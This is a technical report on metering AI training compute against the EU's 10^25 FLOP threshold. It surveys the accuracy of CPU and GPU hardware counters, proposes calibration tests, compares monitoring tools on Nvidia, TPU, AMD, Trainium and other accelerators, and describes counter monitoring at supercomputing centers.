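Correction matters most near the threshold. If a run with full recomputation and 5% padding had an uncorrected counter total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the operations that the guidelines require the provider to count would total about 8.6 × 10^24. The model would be below the EU's 10^25 threshold, but the uncorrected total would place it above.

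## Testing a counter against work of known size: lessons from CPU counters

The error budget assumes that an operator's chips behave like the ones Nvidia tested. The operator can check this by running a program whose true count is easy to work out in advance and comparing that count with the reading. Researchers have tested CPU counters this way for many years and found errors ranging from a tiny fraction of a percent to a factor of six. They could usually correct the small errors, but they could not correct the largest one.

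### Counting instructions

*Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (Weaver, Terpstra and Moore, 2013) gives a simple example of a program with a known instruction count. The program executes three setup instructions, runs a two-instruction loop 4,999,997 times, and ends with three more instructions. The total is 3 + 2 × 4,999,997 + 3, or exactly 10 million instructions.

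The counter in this test records retired instructions, meaning those the processor completes. Processors also start some instructions and later abandon them, for example after wrongly guessing which branch a program will take. How many they abandon depends on the chip, but the number of retired instructions should depend only on the program and its input.

Weaver and McKee (2008), in *Can Hardware Performance Counters be Trusted?*, tested CPU counters by running two standard sets of large benchmark programs on nine machines that used x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. Without special preparation, the standard deviation of the counts was up to 1.07% of their mean. After they corrected for the causes of variation they found, the standard deviation fell below 0.002% of the mean for every program.

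The largest differences came from one instruction that Pentium 4 chips counted twice. A graphics program executed it almost 7 billion times, which raised the total by 2.44%. Weaver and McKee found the instruction through a tedious search of the program's source code, then counted its occurrences with another tool and adjusted the totals.

In other cases the counter was right, and the program really did execute a different number of instructions each time. This happened with two programs that used memory addresses to organize their data, because Linux randomizes those addresses for security. Weaver and McKee turned the randomization off. They also gave every machine exactly 422 bytes of environment variables, since the size of these variables shifts the addresses too.

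The expected count can also be wrong. Two of the software tools that Weaver and McKee used for comparison counted every repetition of a repeated string instruction, but according to the processor manuals, all the repetitions together are one instruction. For one video-compression program, the tools' totals were 443 billion instructions too high, or 15.7%.

### Interrupts and page faults

In an extended version of the 2013 study, Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2021) describe a test program of about 227 million instructions, which they ran ten times on each of eleven x86 designs. They wrote it in assembly language so that no compiler could change the instructions. Each hardware interrupt, such as the regular signal from the system timer, added an extra count to most of the events they tested, as did each page fault, which occurs when a program first accesses a new piece of memory. The processor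 probably counts part of the return from the operating-system kernel as part of the program.

Nobody can predict how many interrupts will occur, but many processors can count them, so a tester can subtract them from the final count. This doesn't help someone who needs the processor to stop after exactly one million instructions, but a compute meter only needs totals.

The study also shows that a repeatable reading can be wrong. For one large benchmark, the readings stayed within 70 instructions of their average of about 42 billion, but that average was 256 million, or 0.6%, above the count from a software tool that tracks every instruction. More runs would have measured this difference more precisely without reducing it. Weaver and colleagues had not fully explained such differences.

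In *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, Das, Werner and colleagues repeated the 2008 work a decade later on three newer Intel designs. They ran 21 short programs 100 times each. Every program's count was at least one too high, and in the cases they investigated further, the excess matched the number of page faults. The count for a loop of about two million instructions was 246 too high, an error of 0.01%.

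They also found an apparent undercount, but the counter was probably working as designed, apart from the extra counts from page faults. They expected a program that repeated a string instruction a million times to produce 1,000,007 counts, but the counter showed 254. If the repeated instruction counts only once, as in the manuals that Weaver and McKee followed, the expected total is 8. An equivalent program written as a loop showed 246 more counts than expected, and adding those to 8 gives exactly 254.

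Das and colleagues also reviewed 41 security papers that relied on counters. Only four acknowledged that readings can vary between identical runs, and none tried to correct the error.

### Floating-point counts on Sandy Bridge

Floating-point events are closer to what a compute meter needs, and they performed much worse. When Weaver and colleagues ran their 227-million-instruction program on Intel chips, the same floating-point event code gave 23.1 million counts on Sandy Bridge and 5.4 million on the next generation, Ivy Bridge. On one AMD chip, another event gave 276 million counts, more than the program's total number of instructions. Some events counted only arithmetic, some counted any instruction that involved floating-point numbers, and some counted the smaller internal steps into which the processor breaks instructions.

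LIKWID's *intel sandybridge and counting flops* (2012), a post from a performance-tools project, explains that Intel had also switched from counting retired floating-point instructions to counting executed ones with the Nehalem generation. The new counts were slightly too high because they included abandoned work.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Notes on the mystery of hardware cache performance counters* (2013) attributes the overcount on Sandy Bridge to instructions that the processor issues before their data has arrived from memory. The processor rejects such an instruction and issues it again later, perhaps many times, and the counter advances on each attempt. For large matrix multiplications, which rarely wait for memory, the overcount could be as low as a few percent. For STREAM, a benchmark that moves long arrays through memory, the counter could show four to six times the true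 number.

McCalpin, in *Preventing FP overcounts for AVX instructions on Sandy Bridge*, ran a part of the STREAM benchmark that should have produced 20 million counts. He got 83 million with one thread and 122 million with eight. He then changed the program so that its arithmetic no longer took inputs directly from memory, and the counts fell to 20.06 million and 20.32 million.

*Fluctuating FLOP count on Sandy Bridge* describes a smaller test with an expected count of 10 million. The measured count was very close to that with arrays of 100 numbers, but rose as high as 16.8 million when the same amount of arithmetic was done on arrays of four million numbers.

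Notes from PAPI, a project that gives programs a common interface to counters, instead attribute the excess to register loads and other non-arithmetic instructions that the event includes. McCalpin's result is strong evidence against this, because his modified program executed more load instructions but its count fell. In styc's test, array size should have made little difference if the counter had simply included loads.

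Dividing by a fixed number could not correct this error because the overcount depended on clock speed, memory latency and competition between cores, among other things. McCalpin's solution worked, but it required changing the program he wanted to measure. Intel also offers an emulator that counts instructions as the program runs, which gives an independent count for a short test. If an instruction performs eight fused multiply-adds, each counted as two operations, and runs 500 times, it contributes 8 × 2 × 500 = 8,000 FLOP.

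### Multiplexing errors on CPUs

CPU researchers have also measured the error from multiplexing. When Linux has to share a counter among several events, it scales each count up by

estimated total = count × total time / time observed

In *Tintin*, Li, Sudvarg and colleagues measured 24 events on a processor with only four general-purpose counters per core. They got the true totals by running the same benchmarks with one event assigned permanently to a counter. Linux's estimates were off by 9.01% on average and by 53.27% in the worst case. When they gave more observation time to the events whose counts fluctuated most, the average error fell to 2.91%.

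*BayesPerf* (Banerjee and Kalbarczyk, 2021) found a much larger average error, 40.1%, and reduced it to 7.6% with a statistical model of how events relate to each other. But it compared readings throughout a run, after aligning two runs in time, whereas Li and colleagues compared final totals. Errors at different moments can cancel in a total, so the 9% is more relevant to a meter. Neither figure estimates DCGM's error, because DCGM shares different hardware among different groups of events.

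### Which lessons apply to GPUs

Interrupts and page faults should hardly affect tensor activity, because they add a few CPU instructions but no matrix multiplication. Memory addresses shouldn't matter much either, since multiplying two matrices takes the same number of operations wherever they are stored. The closest GPU equivalent is the choice of kernel. If cuBLAS chooses a kernel with different tiles or a different number format, the chip may do a different amount of work for the same multiplication, so the tester should record the kernel names.

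Unclear definitions are as much of a problem on GPUs as on CPUs. For example, a V100 tensor instruction has two meanings that differ by a factor of 16. The Counter Analysis Toolkit, developed at the University of Tennessee and distributed with PAPI, was designed for this problem. It runs small benchmarks that vary one kind of work in a known way and looks for events whose readings follow the same pattern. An engineer could test a counter that supposedly covers only FP8 this way, by running 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 multiplications in FP8 and then the same numbers in BF16. The reading should double at each step in FP8 and stay at zero in BF16.

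Repeated issue probably doesn't inflate tensor activity. A GPU's scheduler skips warps that are waiting for data, and tensor activity measures cycles when the pipeline is active, not attempts to use it. But this is an inference from Nvidia's descriptions, and the Sandy Bridge counters also looked accurate until someone tested them with data from memory.

The CPU counters counted events, so the researchers could compare the count directly with the expected number. On GPUs, tensor activity is measured as a fraction of cycles, so the test also needs the clock speed.

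### Nvidia's A100 example

Nvidia supplies a load generator called dcgmproftester for testing DCGM's readings. The user chooses a metric and a duration, and the program generates a suitable load, such as 16-bit matrix multiplication for tensor activity. It can also compare its own load with DCGM's reading, but Nvidia switched this comparison off in the documented A100 example.

This is the example in which the generator ran at about 253 trillion FLOP/s, or 81% of the chip's peak, while DCGM showed a tensor activity of 93%. The A100's tensor cores perform 2,048 16-bit FLOP per SM per cycle, and its maximum clock is 1,410 MHz. The two figures therefore agree if

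0.93 × 108 × 2,048 × f = 253 trillion

which gives a clock speed f of about 1,230 MHz, or 87% of the maximum. This is plausible for a sustained load, but the actual clock speed is unknown, and other values would lead to different conclusions about the counter.

| Actual clock during the test | FLOP/s calculated from 93% tensor activity | Error compared with 253 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,410 MHz | 290 trillion | 15% too high |
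| 1,300 MHz | 267 trillion | 6% too high |
| 1,230 MHz | 253 trillion | None |
| 1,170 MHz | 241 trillion | 5% too low |

The example is therefore not a test of accuracy. The two sets of figures may also come from different runs. The generator ran for ten seconds and printed ten results, but DCGM's output has eleven full one-second readings under load and one partial reading.

An engineer can turn the example into a proper test by recording the clock speed alongside tensor activity. Repeating the test with the clock locked at each of two speeds would also help. The calculated FLOP/s should match the generator's figure at both speeds, and if it matches at only one, the conversion is wrong.

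Even then, the test would cover only an easy case. DCGM's memory activity reading stayed at zero throughout the example, so the load hardly used the GPU's main memory. The Sandy Bridge counters were most accurate under similar conditions.

### A calibration procedure

The University of Texas notes recommend that, before measuring anything, testers identify the exact chip, find out which hardware event the name in the software refers to, and read the manufacturer's description and list of known faults. The next step is a test program simple enough to analyze with pencil and paper. For tensor activity, five workloads would cover the main risks.

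| Workload | Expected result | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Idle GPU | Tensor activity of zero | Background work or a constant offset |
| Copying data in GPU memory | Tensor activity of zero | A reading that includes more than matrix arithmetic |
| Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices repeatedly | 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP per multiplication | A wrong conversion factor or clock |
| Multiplying a 64 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix repeatedly | 8.6 × 10^9 FLOP per multiplication | Errors when the arithmetic waits for memory |
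| Switching the large multiplication on and off at several different intervals | The number of multiplications times 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP | Missed readings or badly timed clock samples |

The expected results leave out padding, but the tester can measure it with one Nsight Compute pass and add it to them. Nvidia's matrix tests used a similar method, but each ran a single multiplication continuously, so they did not cover switching between working and idling.

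For example, suppose an H100 completes 189,000 of the large multiplications in five minutes, using BF16 and tiles that fit exactly. The expected total is 2.08 × 10^17 FLOP. If tensor activity times the clock speed averages 1,300 MHz over the same period, the calculated total is

1,300 million × 132 × 4,096 × 300 = 2.11 × 10^17 FLOP

which is about 1.5% too high.

The tester should repeat the multiplications in every number format that the operator uses, and then in a known mixture of formats. An FP8 multiplication should take about half as many active tensor cycles as the same multiplication in BF16. If it takes just as many, cuBLAS may have used a 16-bit kernel.

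Ten runs of each workload, as in the study by Weaver and colleagues, should be enough. If single runs vary by 1%, the average of ten is uncertain by about 0.3%. The tester should restart the monitoring software before each run so that its readings don't always begin at the same point in the load. Testing several GPUs of each model would also help find a faulty or badly configured unit.

The results apply only to the software versions tested. Weaver and colleagues found that Linux's standard branch count was wrong on AMD processors because Linux had selected the wrong event, and they supplied a fix for a later version. A GPU driver or DCGM update could introduce a similar mistake. An update could also change the test load, because dcgmproftester contains kernels in an intermediate form that the driver translates for each chip. The tester should record the versions of the driver, firmware,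 DCGM, CUDA and cuBLAS, and repeat the tests when any of them changes.

A reasonable pass criterion would be an average error of at most 3% for each workload that does matrix arithmetic, with no single run off by more than 5%. For the other two workloads, tensor activity should stay below 0.1%. These limits are a matter of judgement, but a 3% error is only a tenth of the Commission's 30% margin.

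Errors should be expressed as percentages of the expected total, not percentage points of utilization. For example, the GB200's unexplained offset of about one point would pass at an OFU of 55% but fail at 20%. A test that used only large, efficient multiplications would miss that failure.

If a counter is off by the same percentage on every workload, the operator can correct its readings with a single factor. If the error changes with the workload, as it did on Sandy Bridge, the operator should use the counter only for the kinds of work it passed on. A counter that was accurate for large multiplications but not for memory-limited ones could still meter most language-model training, but its readings for synthetic data generation would be unreliable.

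## Comparing readings across TPUs, AMD GPUs and other accelerators

A calibration holds only for the kind of chip tested. Developers also train large models on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), AMD's Instinct GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and the EU's threshold applies to all of them. AMD's hardware counts matrix operations directly in FLOP, which suits a compute meter better than Nvidia's measure of tensor activity. Google's profiler also displays FLOP figures, but they come from the compiler instead of the chip.

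### Google TPUs

A TPU multiplies matrices in a matrix unit, or MXU, which is the closest match to an Nvidia tensor core. OpenXLA's *Utilization Viewer*, a manual for part of Google's open-source profiler XProf, shows Google's "TensorCore" as a whole processing core that contains the MXU along with separate units for vectors, transposes and other work.

Google offers two percentages for routine monitoring, duty cycle and TensorCore utilization. Duty cycle is the share of time the chip spent executing a compiled program, so it has the same faults as GPU utilization. TensorCore utilization is more useful, but Google Cloud describes it in two ways. *Monitor TPUs* defines it as the TensorCore operations performed over a period, divided by the number the chip could have performed. *TPU Monitoring Library* describes it as "the percentage of operations that are part of the TensorCore operations",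 which, taken literally, is a share of all operations and could be high on a nearly idle chip. The two pages probably describe the same reading, but an engineer can multiply it by the chip's peak FLOP/s to estimate the actual rate only if the first definition is correct. Neither page makes clear whether vector operations count.

The library samples TensorCore utilization for 10 microseconds every second, and users cannot change this rate. It therefore observes only one hundred-thousandth of a run, but the random error is still small. Suppose the MXU is busy 40% of the time and each sample catches it either fully busy or idle. After n samples, the standard error is

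√(0.4 × 0.6 / n)

or about 0.8 percentage points after an hour and 0.17 after a day. The 95% error after a day would be ±0.33 points, less than 1% of the total. This assumes that the samples fall at random moments. If a training step took exactly one second, every sample on a chip could fall at the same point in the step, and the operator could not test for this by changing the rate.

XProf can read the hardware counters without such gaps. One counter records matrix-multiplication instructions, and the MXU can complete one of these every eight cycles, or 125 million in a billion cycles. If it executes 50 million in that time, its utilization is 40%. The manual does not give the number of operations per instruction, so the engineer has to multiply the utilization by the chip's peak rate, corrected for the clock speed, to get the achieved rate.

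According to OpenXLA's *Perf Counters*, XProf usually clears the counters at the start of a profile and reads them once at the end. Each profile therefore gives a complete count for its period. Users can also read the counters repeatedly during a profile, and OpenXLA's *XProf Kernel User Guide* explains that they can choose which counters to read and how often. The default interval is 10 milliseconds and the minimum is one microsecond. OpenXLA's *XProf* reports that profiling overhead on TPUs is typically less than 1%.

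A detailed profile of a whole run would be too large to keep. Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026) describes a feature that keeps the last 90 seconds of data in about 2 GB of host memory. At that rate, saving everything would take about 1.9 TB per host per day. An operator metering compute would record only a few counters, along with the voltage and frequency state that the feature also collects.

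TPUs also have a diagnostic module, TPU-Z, which, unlike DCGM, reports a fingerprint of the program each core is executing. Logging these fingerprints could help an inspector distinguish a training run from other work on the same chips.

Customers who rent TPUs have a lot of control over the routine readings. Google's collector runs inside the customer's virtual machine, and the customer can replace its configuration. If the new configuration doesn't include Google's monitoring service as a destination, that service stops receiving the readings. Customers who build their own operating-system images have to install the collector themselves. When Google trains its own models, it controls both the chips and the software.

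### FLOP figures from a compiler

XProf also shows a rate in FLOP/s for each operation in a program, based on a measured duration and a FLOP count calculated by the compiler. *How To Scale Your Model* explains that most TPU programmers write in JAX, and the XLA compiler translates their code into a program for the chip. XLA represents the work as high-level operations (HLO) on matrices of known size, so it can calculate the required FLOP before the program runs. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* and *HLO Op Profile Tool* both describe XProf dividing this figure by the measured duration.

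Like Google, Graphcore combines estimates with measurements. The profiler for its AI chips can list FLOP next to measured cycles, but according to Graphcore's *Viewing an Operations Summary*, the FLOP figures are estimates that users have to switch on.

A FLOP total calculated from XProf's rates depends only on the compiler's figure for each operation and how many times the operation ran, because the measured duration cancels out. Suppose the compiler assigns 10^12 FLOP to an operation that takes 10 milliseconds. XProf would show 100 trillion FLOP/s. If a memory delay doubled the duration, XProf would show 50 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying either rate by its duration gives 10^12 FLOP.

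A hardware count includes padding and can be wrong because of the clock, the sampling or an unclear event definition. None of this affects the compiler's figure, but that figure can be wrong because it describes the planned program, and it is not evidence of what the chip did. If the compiler uses the original matrix sizes, its figure is closer than a hardware count to what the European Commission asks for.

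The compiler can also help account for recomputation, or "rematerialization". XProf labels the recomputed operations, so an operator could subtract their FLOP from the total. The operator should first check that the label covers recomputation the developer requested as well as any the compiler added.

The main weakness is code that the compiler cannot analyze. Developers write some TPU kernels by hand in Pallas, and XLA treats each one as a "custom call". According to OpenXLA's kernel guide, these calls typically remain "black boxes" in XProf's event traces. If XLA has no FLOP figure for such a kernel, the total omits its arithmetic even though the MXU executes it. The undercount could be large for a model trained on long texts, because developers often use handwritten kernels for attention.

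Profiler settings can also remove work from the statistics, as a test in OpenXLA's *custom call profiling* shows. The test ran a handwritten attention kernel ten times on a TPU v6e. With ordinary settings, XProf's operation table listed the kernel with a total time of 28.4 milliseconds. Fine-grained tracing made the trace file more than six times as large, but the kernel disappeared from the kernel statistics. The operation table showed no data or only idle time, so an auditor relying on it would have concluded that the chip had done nothing.

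Some of XProf's displays combine measured and planned values. Google's post of March 2026 says that a new view of machine instructions reports utilization without relying on static compiler estimates. But Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (June 2026) says that hardware markers record when a block of instructions runs, while the utilization values shown for that block come from static analysis. If that is right, the view shows when the work happened but does not measure how busy the MXU was. An auditor who wants a measurement should use the MXU utilization on XProf's summary page. OpenXLA's *Overview Page* says that this figure comes from hardware counters and covers only training.

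### AMD Instinct GPUs

AMD's matrix counters are the closest existing match for a FLOP meter. *MI200 Performance Counters and Metrics* lists separate counters for matrix operations in FP16, BF16, FP32 and 8-bit integer formats. Each counter records operations in units of 512, so an engineer can multiply the reading by 512 to get FLOP without needing the clock speed, the peak rate or the developer's account of the number formats.

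This also makes the counters easy to test. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 2^40 FLOP, so if the matrices aren't padded, the counter for the format in use should advance by exactly 2^31, or about 2.15 billion. If it advances by half that, it is probably counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation.

The newer MI300X supports FP8, which the MI200 series does not. AMD's *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* includes matrix-operation counters, but an engineer should confirm that the chip has an FP8 counter before metering an FP8 run. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* says that FLOP counters are not available on all Instinct GPUs.

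The same manual defines a metric called VALU FLOPs, which covers only the vector units and excludes matrix instructions. Someone who took it for the chip's total would miss almost all of the computation in a training run. The names are confusing because the counter for VALU instructions does include matrix instructions. AMD also calculates some of its percentages, though not the FLOP counts, from the maximum clock speed, which it says may be unrealistic for some workloads.

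AMD's profiler rocprof can collect only a limited number of counters in one pass. The user lists them in a text file, and if the counters on one line conflict, rocprof returns an error and suggests another arrangement, according to training slides on AMD's tools. This is safer than DCGM's automatic multiplexing. A meter needs only the counters for the formats in use, which may fit in a single pass. But rocprof profiles only programs that someone starts through it, so it does not replace a monitor that covers everything running on the chip.

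AMD's tools also report a simple utilization percentage. Omnitrace, an older tool, has a reading called GPUBusy, which AMD describes as the percentage of time the GPU was busy. This reading is no better than Nvidia's GPU utilization for estimating FLOP.

### AWS Trainium

Neuron Monitor, Amazon's routine monitoring tool, reports a utilization percentage and a FLOP/s rate for each core every five seconds by default, according to AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide*. Each report includes the actual length of its period, so a collector could calculate a FLOP total by multiplying each rate by its period and adding up the results.

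However, the guide does not explain how the tool counts the operations. The tool's "neuron_hw_counters" readings count only memory errors. Bindplane's *AWS Neuron*, a guide from a monitoring-software company, says that Amazon's runtime software produces the utilization and FLOP readings only while a program is executing a model. The FLOP rate could therefore come from the compiled program instead of a hardware counter, but neither guide says which.

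Bindplane also warns that a collector that reads more often than the monitor updates will receive duplicate reports. If the monitor updated every ten seconds and the collector read it every five, adding up all the reports would double the total. Users can change the monitor's interval and choose which readings it collects. Any user of the host can read the driver's own files, but most of the performance readings come from the monitor.

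The *Neuron Explorer Glossary*, which covers Amazon's profiler, defines "raw_flops" as the number of floating-point operations the hardware executed. Its "adjusted_flops" counts an FP8 operation as half an operation because the chip runs FP8 twice as fast as BF16. XProf's "normalized" FLOP rate makes a similar adjustment. Adjusted figures help engineers compare efficiency, but the European Commission counts operations equally in every format. A run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in FP8 would appear as 8 × 10^24 after adjustment, which is below the EU threshold.

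Trainium's matrix engine can transpose matrices (swap their rows and columns), and the profiler includes these operations in the hardware total. A TPU has a separate unit for transposes, so the same model could have a higher executed total on Trainium even if the required operations were identical. The profiler reports the share of FLOP spent on transposes, so an operator can subtract it.

Trainium also slows down differently from an H100. To limit its power, current or temperature, it caps the utilization of its matrix engine. After an idle gap, a Trainium2 engine starts at about 50% utilization and takes about three microseconds to reach full speed. Nvidia's clock correction may not work for Trainium, since applying it could subtract the same slowdown twice.

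Neuron Explorer is better for checking samples than for metering a whole run, because a device profile on Trainium2 reserves about 5 GB of the chip's memory. An operator could profile a few steps and compare raw_flops with the monitor's figure for the same period. Close agreement across several workloads would be good evidence that the monitor's rate is usable.

### Intel Gaudi and Huawei Ascend

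A rule for all large training runs would also have to cover Intel's Gaudi and Huawei's Ascend chips. Their status tools, hl-smi and npu-smi, display utilization percentages. To convert these percentages into FLOP, an inspector would need to know what event each one counts, how often the tool samples it, and whether the denominator is time, cycles or operations. Without these details from the manufacturer, a percentage shows only that the chip was in use.

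### Equal percentages and unequal work

A reading of 40% can represent very different amounts of work on different accelerators. The table assumes BF16 arithmetic and treats the TPU and AMD percentages as shares of peak FLOP/s. AMD (2024) gives the MI300X's peak as 1,307 trillion FLOP/s. *TPU Profiling*, a blog post by yashjayswal24, quotes a peak of 197 trillion FLOP/s for the TPU v5e.

| Chip and reading | FLOP/s | FLOP in one day |
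|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e, 40% of peak | 79 trillion | 6.8 × 10^18 |
| H100, 40% tensor activity at 1,352 MHz | 292 trillion | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| H100, 40% tensor activity at 1,700 MHz | 368 trillion | 3.2 × 10^19 |
| MI300X, 40% of peak | 523 trillion | 4.5 × 10^19 |

The MI300X does 6.6 times as much work as the TPU at the same percentage reading. Even two identical H100s differ by 26% because they run at different clock speeds.

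Padding adds another difference, because chips process matrices in blocks of different sizes. If a matrix has 160 rows, a chip that works in blocks of 64 rounds them up to 192, which is 20% more work. A chip that works in blocks of 128 rounds them up to 256, which is 60% more. The second chip's hardware count is therefore a third higher than the first's for the same result.

These differences matter most when a developer uses several kinds of chip for one model. Suppose a provider trains for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) on 1,000 TPU v5e chips at 60% of peak and 1,000 H100s at 30%. The totals are

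TPUs: 0.60 × 197 trillion × 1,000 × 2,592,000 = 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

H100s: 0.30 × 989 trillion × 1,000 × 2,592,000 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The H100s did 2.5 times as much work at half the percentage. Together, the chips executed 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission's formula can give a different answer. Its average peak for this mixture of chips is 593 trillion FLOP/s. If the provider also takes a simple average of the two percentages, 45%, the formula gives

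2,000 × 2,592,000 × 593 trillion × 0.45 = 1.38 × 10^24 FLOP

The reported total is 29% too high, which puts the true total 22% below it. The averaging alone has therefore used up about three quarters of the 30% margin. The provider can avoid the error by applying the formula to each type of chip separately, or by weighting the percentages by each chip's peak rate, which gives an average of 35%.

Using the wrong reading would cause a larger error. If the TPUs had a duty cycle of 95% and the provider entered that instead of 60%, it would overstate their work by 58%.

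### Evidence of accuracy

The accuracy figures for tensor activity and OFU come from Nvidia chips, so they do not show how accurate the counters on other accelerators are. The Google Cloud and AWS monitoring guides define their utilization readings but give no error margin.

The TPU Profiling post compares one profiler timing with a known amount of work. A matrix multiplication of 17.59 trillion FLOP on a TPU v5e should take 89.3 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. The profiler recorded 94.1 milliseconds, so the chip reached about 95% of its peak. This suggests that the published peak is realistic, but it doesn't validate a hardware counter, because the number of operations was calculated from the matrix sizes. It is also a single result on a personal blog.

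Operators should therefore run the calibration tests on any of these chips before using its counters as a meter. The workloads can stay the same, but the expected padding has to match each chip. For TPUs and Trainium, the tests should include a handwritten kernel to check whether the reported FLOP depend on the information available to the compiler.

### A common definition

The table compares the main tools. DCGM is included as a reference.

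| Tool | What the chip measures | What comes from software | Interval | FLOP total | Who can configure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DCGM | Active tensor-core cycles | Number formats, from the developer or a separate profile | 1 second by default | Yes, with the clock and formats | Host administrator |
| Google's TPU monitoring | TensorCore utilization | Duty cycle, from the runtime | 10 microseconds per second; 5 seconds for duty cycle | Approximate, using the peak rate | Customer, within the virtual machine |
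| Google XProf | Matrix instructions and cycles | FLOP per operation, from the compiler | Length of the profile, or a chosen interval | Yes, from the compiler; approximate from the counters | User who starts the profile |
| AMD rocprof | Matrix operations by format, on supported chips | Choice of counters | Each kernel | Yes, directly | User who starts the program |
| AWS Neuron Monitor | Not specified for FLOP | Readings supplied by the runtime | 5 seconds by default | Yes, but the counting method is unclear | User of the host |
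| AWS Neuron Explorer | Executed operations | Adjustment for number formats | Length of the profile | Yes, as raw_flops | User who captures the profile |
| Intel hl-smi, Huawei npu-smi | Utilization; definition to be confirmed | To be confirmed | To be confirmed | Not from the percentage alone | To be confirmed |

A rule that covers chips from several makers should require an operation count instead of a percentage. A workable minimum definition would be the number of floating-point operations that a chip's matrix units executed between two stated times, listed separately by number format. A multiplication and an addition would count as two operations. The count would include padding, recomputation and transposes, but not multiplications that the hardware skips because of structured sparsity. It would not convert operations in FP8 or any other format to BF16 equivalents.

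The provider would also have to state whether the number came from a hardware counter or a compiler, and what share of the period the tool observed. If the provider calculated the number from a percentage, it would have to give the denominator, the clock and the peak rate.

AMD's matrix counters already fit this definition on the chips that have them, and AWS's raw_flops appears to fit if the user separates the formats. Nvidia and Google users would have to convert their readings. The two companies could remove that step by publishing a running total of operations for each format.

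This definition covers executed operations, so a provider would still need a separate figure for the operations that the law counts. The provider can calculate that figure the same way on every chip. MaxText's *performance metrics*, for example, describes training software that adds up the matrix multiplications in one training step. If the provider submitted both figures for each type of chip, an inspector could divide the number of executed operations by the number the law counts and investigate any ratio below 1.

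## Running counters continuously: the experience of supercomputing centers

A calibration test takes minutes, but a meter for a training run has to work for months on thousands of chips. Publicly funded supercomputing centers have the longest public record of running hardware counters at this scale. Some have read them on nearly every job since at least 2011, mainly to find wasteful programs and failing machines.

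### TACC Stats and XDMoD

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) developed an early system of this kind, TACC Stats. *Enabling Comprehensive Data-Driven System Management for Large Computational Facilities*, by Browne, DeLeon and colleagues, describes its use on Ranger, a cluster of 3,936 nodes (separate computers that share a network). A small program on each node set the counters when a job began, read them every ten minutes and again when the job ended, and labeled each reading with the job's number. The center loaded the readings into a database with its accounting records, and a web tool called XDMoD turned them into reports for users, support staff and funding agencies. Later systems have the same parts.

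Between June 2011 and January 2013, Ranger ran 521,010 jobs longer than ten minutes. Its counters showed an average of less than 20 trillion FLOP/s, or 3.5% of the machine's peak of 579 trillion. Assuming 50% utilization, as the European Commission does in its examples, would have overstated the total by a factor of more than 14. Ranger used CPUs for scientific work, so its utilization is weak evidence about AI training, but it shows how far an assumed utilization can be from a measured one. TACC could not compare Ranger's average with that of Lonestar4, another of its clusters, because the counters there recorded different floating-point events.

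The center's next large machine, Stampede, had Sandy Bridge processors, whose floating-point counters advance each time an instruction is reissued. *Comprehensive Resource Use Monitoring for HPC Systems with TACC Stats* reports counts that differed from the expected values by an order of magnitude. The center kept collecting them on every node for years, but treated them only as a rough sign of whether a program used the processor's vector units.

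A long-running meter must also handle counters that reach their maximum and restart from zero. A 40-bit counter that advances three billion times a second restarts about every six minutes, so readings taken ten minutes apart don't show whether it has restarted once or twice. Evans and colleagues calculated that none of their counters could restart more than once between readings, which let the software correct the totals.

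TACC Stats continues as HPCPerf Stats. According to TACC's *HPCPerf Stats*, the tool runs on all the center's systems and flags jobs that leave nodes idle or suddenly slow down.

### LDMS

Many large machines use a different collector, the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS). *The Lightweight Distributed Metric Service* (Agelastos, Allan and colleagues, 2014) presented it as a way to monitor whole systems continuously. *Large-scale Persistent Numerical Data Source Monitoring System Experiences* (Brandt, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) describes two years of running it on Blue Waters, a US machine with 27,648 nodes, 4,228 of which had an Nvidia GPU.

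The collector on each node takes a reading once a minute and stores it in memory. Four other computers fetch the readings over the network without using the node's processor. At first each node took readings on its own schedule, so the team could not reconstruct the state of the whole machine at any one moment. The team then set every node to take its reading at the same time by its own clock, and the readings fell within about four milliseconds of each other.

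### GPU counters on Perlmutter

Perlmutter, at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), has 7,168 A100 GPUs, four in each of its 1,792 GPU nodes. LDMS collects DCGM readings from all of them every ten seconds, and users cannot change this interval. *Longitudinal Analysis of GPU Workloads on Perlmutter* (Cankur, Austin and Bhatele, 2025) covers about four months of these readings from 2023, spanning 345,154 jobs. A later analysis by the group covers one month and 75,703 jobs. It includes only counters that NERSC staff had validated, because hardware counters can be noisy.

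The LDMS readings don't include job numbers, so Cankur and colleagues matched them by node and time with the records of Slurm, the software that assigns jobs to nodes. This works well on Perlmutter because a job normally gets whole GPU nodes to itself. With a reading every ten seconds, the match can be off by up to ten seconds at each end of a job. The combined 20 seconds is 11% of a three-minute job but negligible for a training run that lasts weeks.

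In the four-month data, jobs with an average GPU utilization below 20% made up 30.5% of all jobs and used 22.7% of GPU hours. GPU utilization usually overstates the work done, so the chips probably ran further below their peak arithmetic rate than these figures suggest. In the one-month data, 12% of four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs. An estimate based on GPU hours would count all four, so the counters are useful for checking both the number of chips in the Commission's formula and their utilization.

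The later analysis also found that 44% of jobs used only the GPU's 64-bit arithmetic units, while 6% used only the tensor cores. A meter based on tensor activity would have recorded almost nothing for the first group. AI training mainly uses the tensor cores, so Perlmutter is better evidence about how to collect readings than about how to convert them into FLOP.

### NVML GPM at Aachen

RWTH Aachen University has tested the newer NVML GPM interface on a smaller scale. In January 2026, Wassermann and colleagues reported on four weeks of production data from 52 nodes with four H100s each. At one reading a minute, that is about 8.4 million readings of each metric if none were missing.

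GPM's SM activity had a correlation of 0.95 with the GPU's power draw, which the GPU measures separately. The correlation was 0.86 for GPM's version of the utilization percentage and 0.79 for the ordinary version from nvidia-smi. This suggests that GPM's SM activity follows real work closely, though power draw is not a count of operations.

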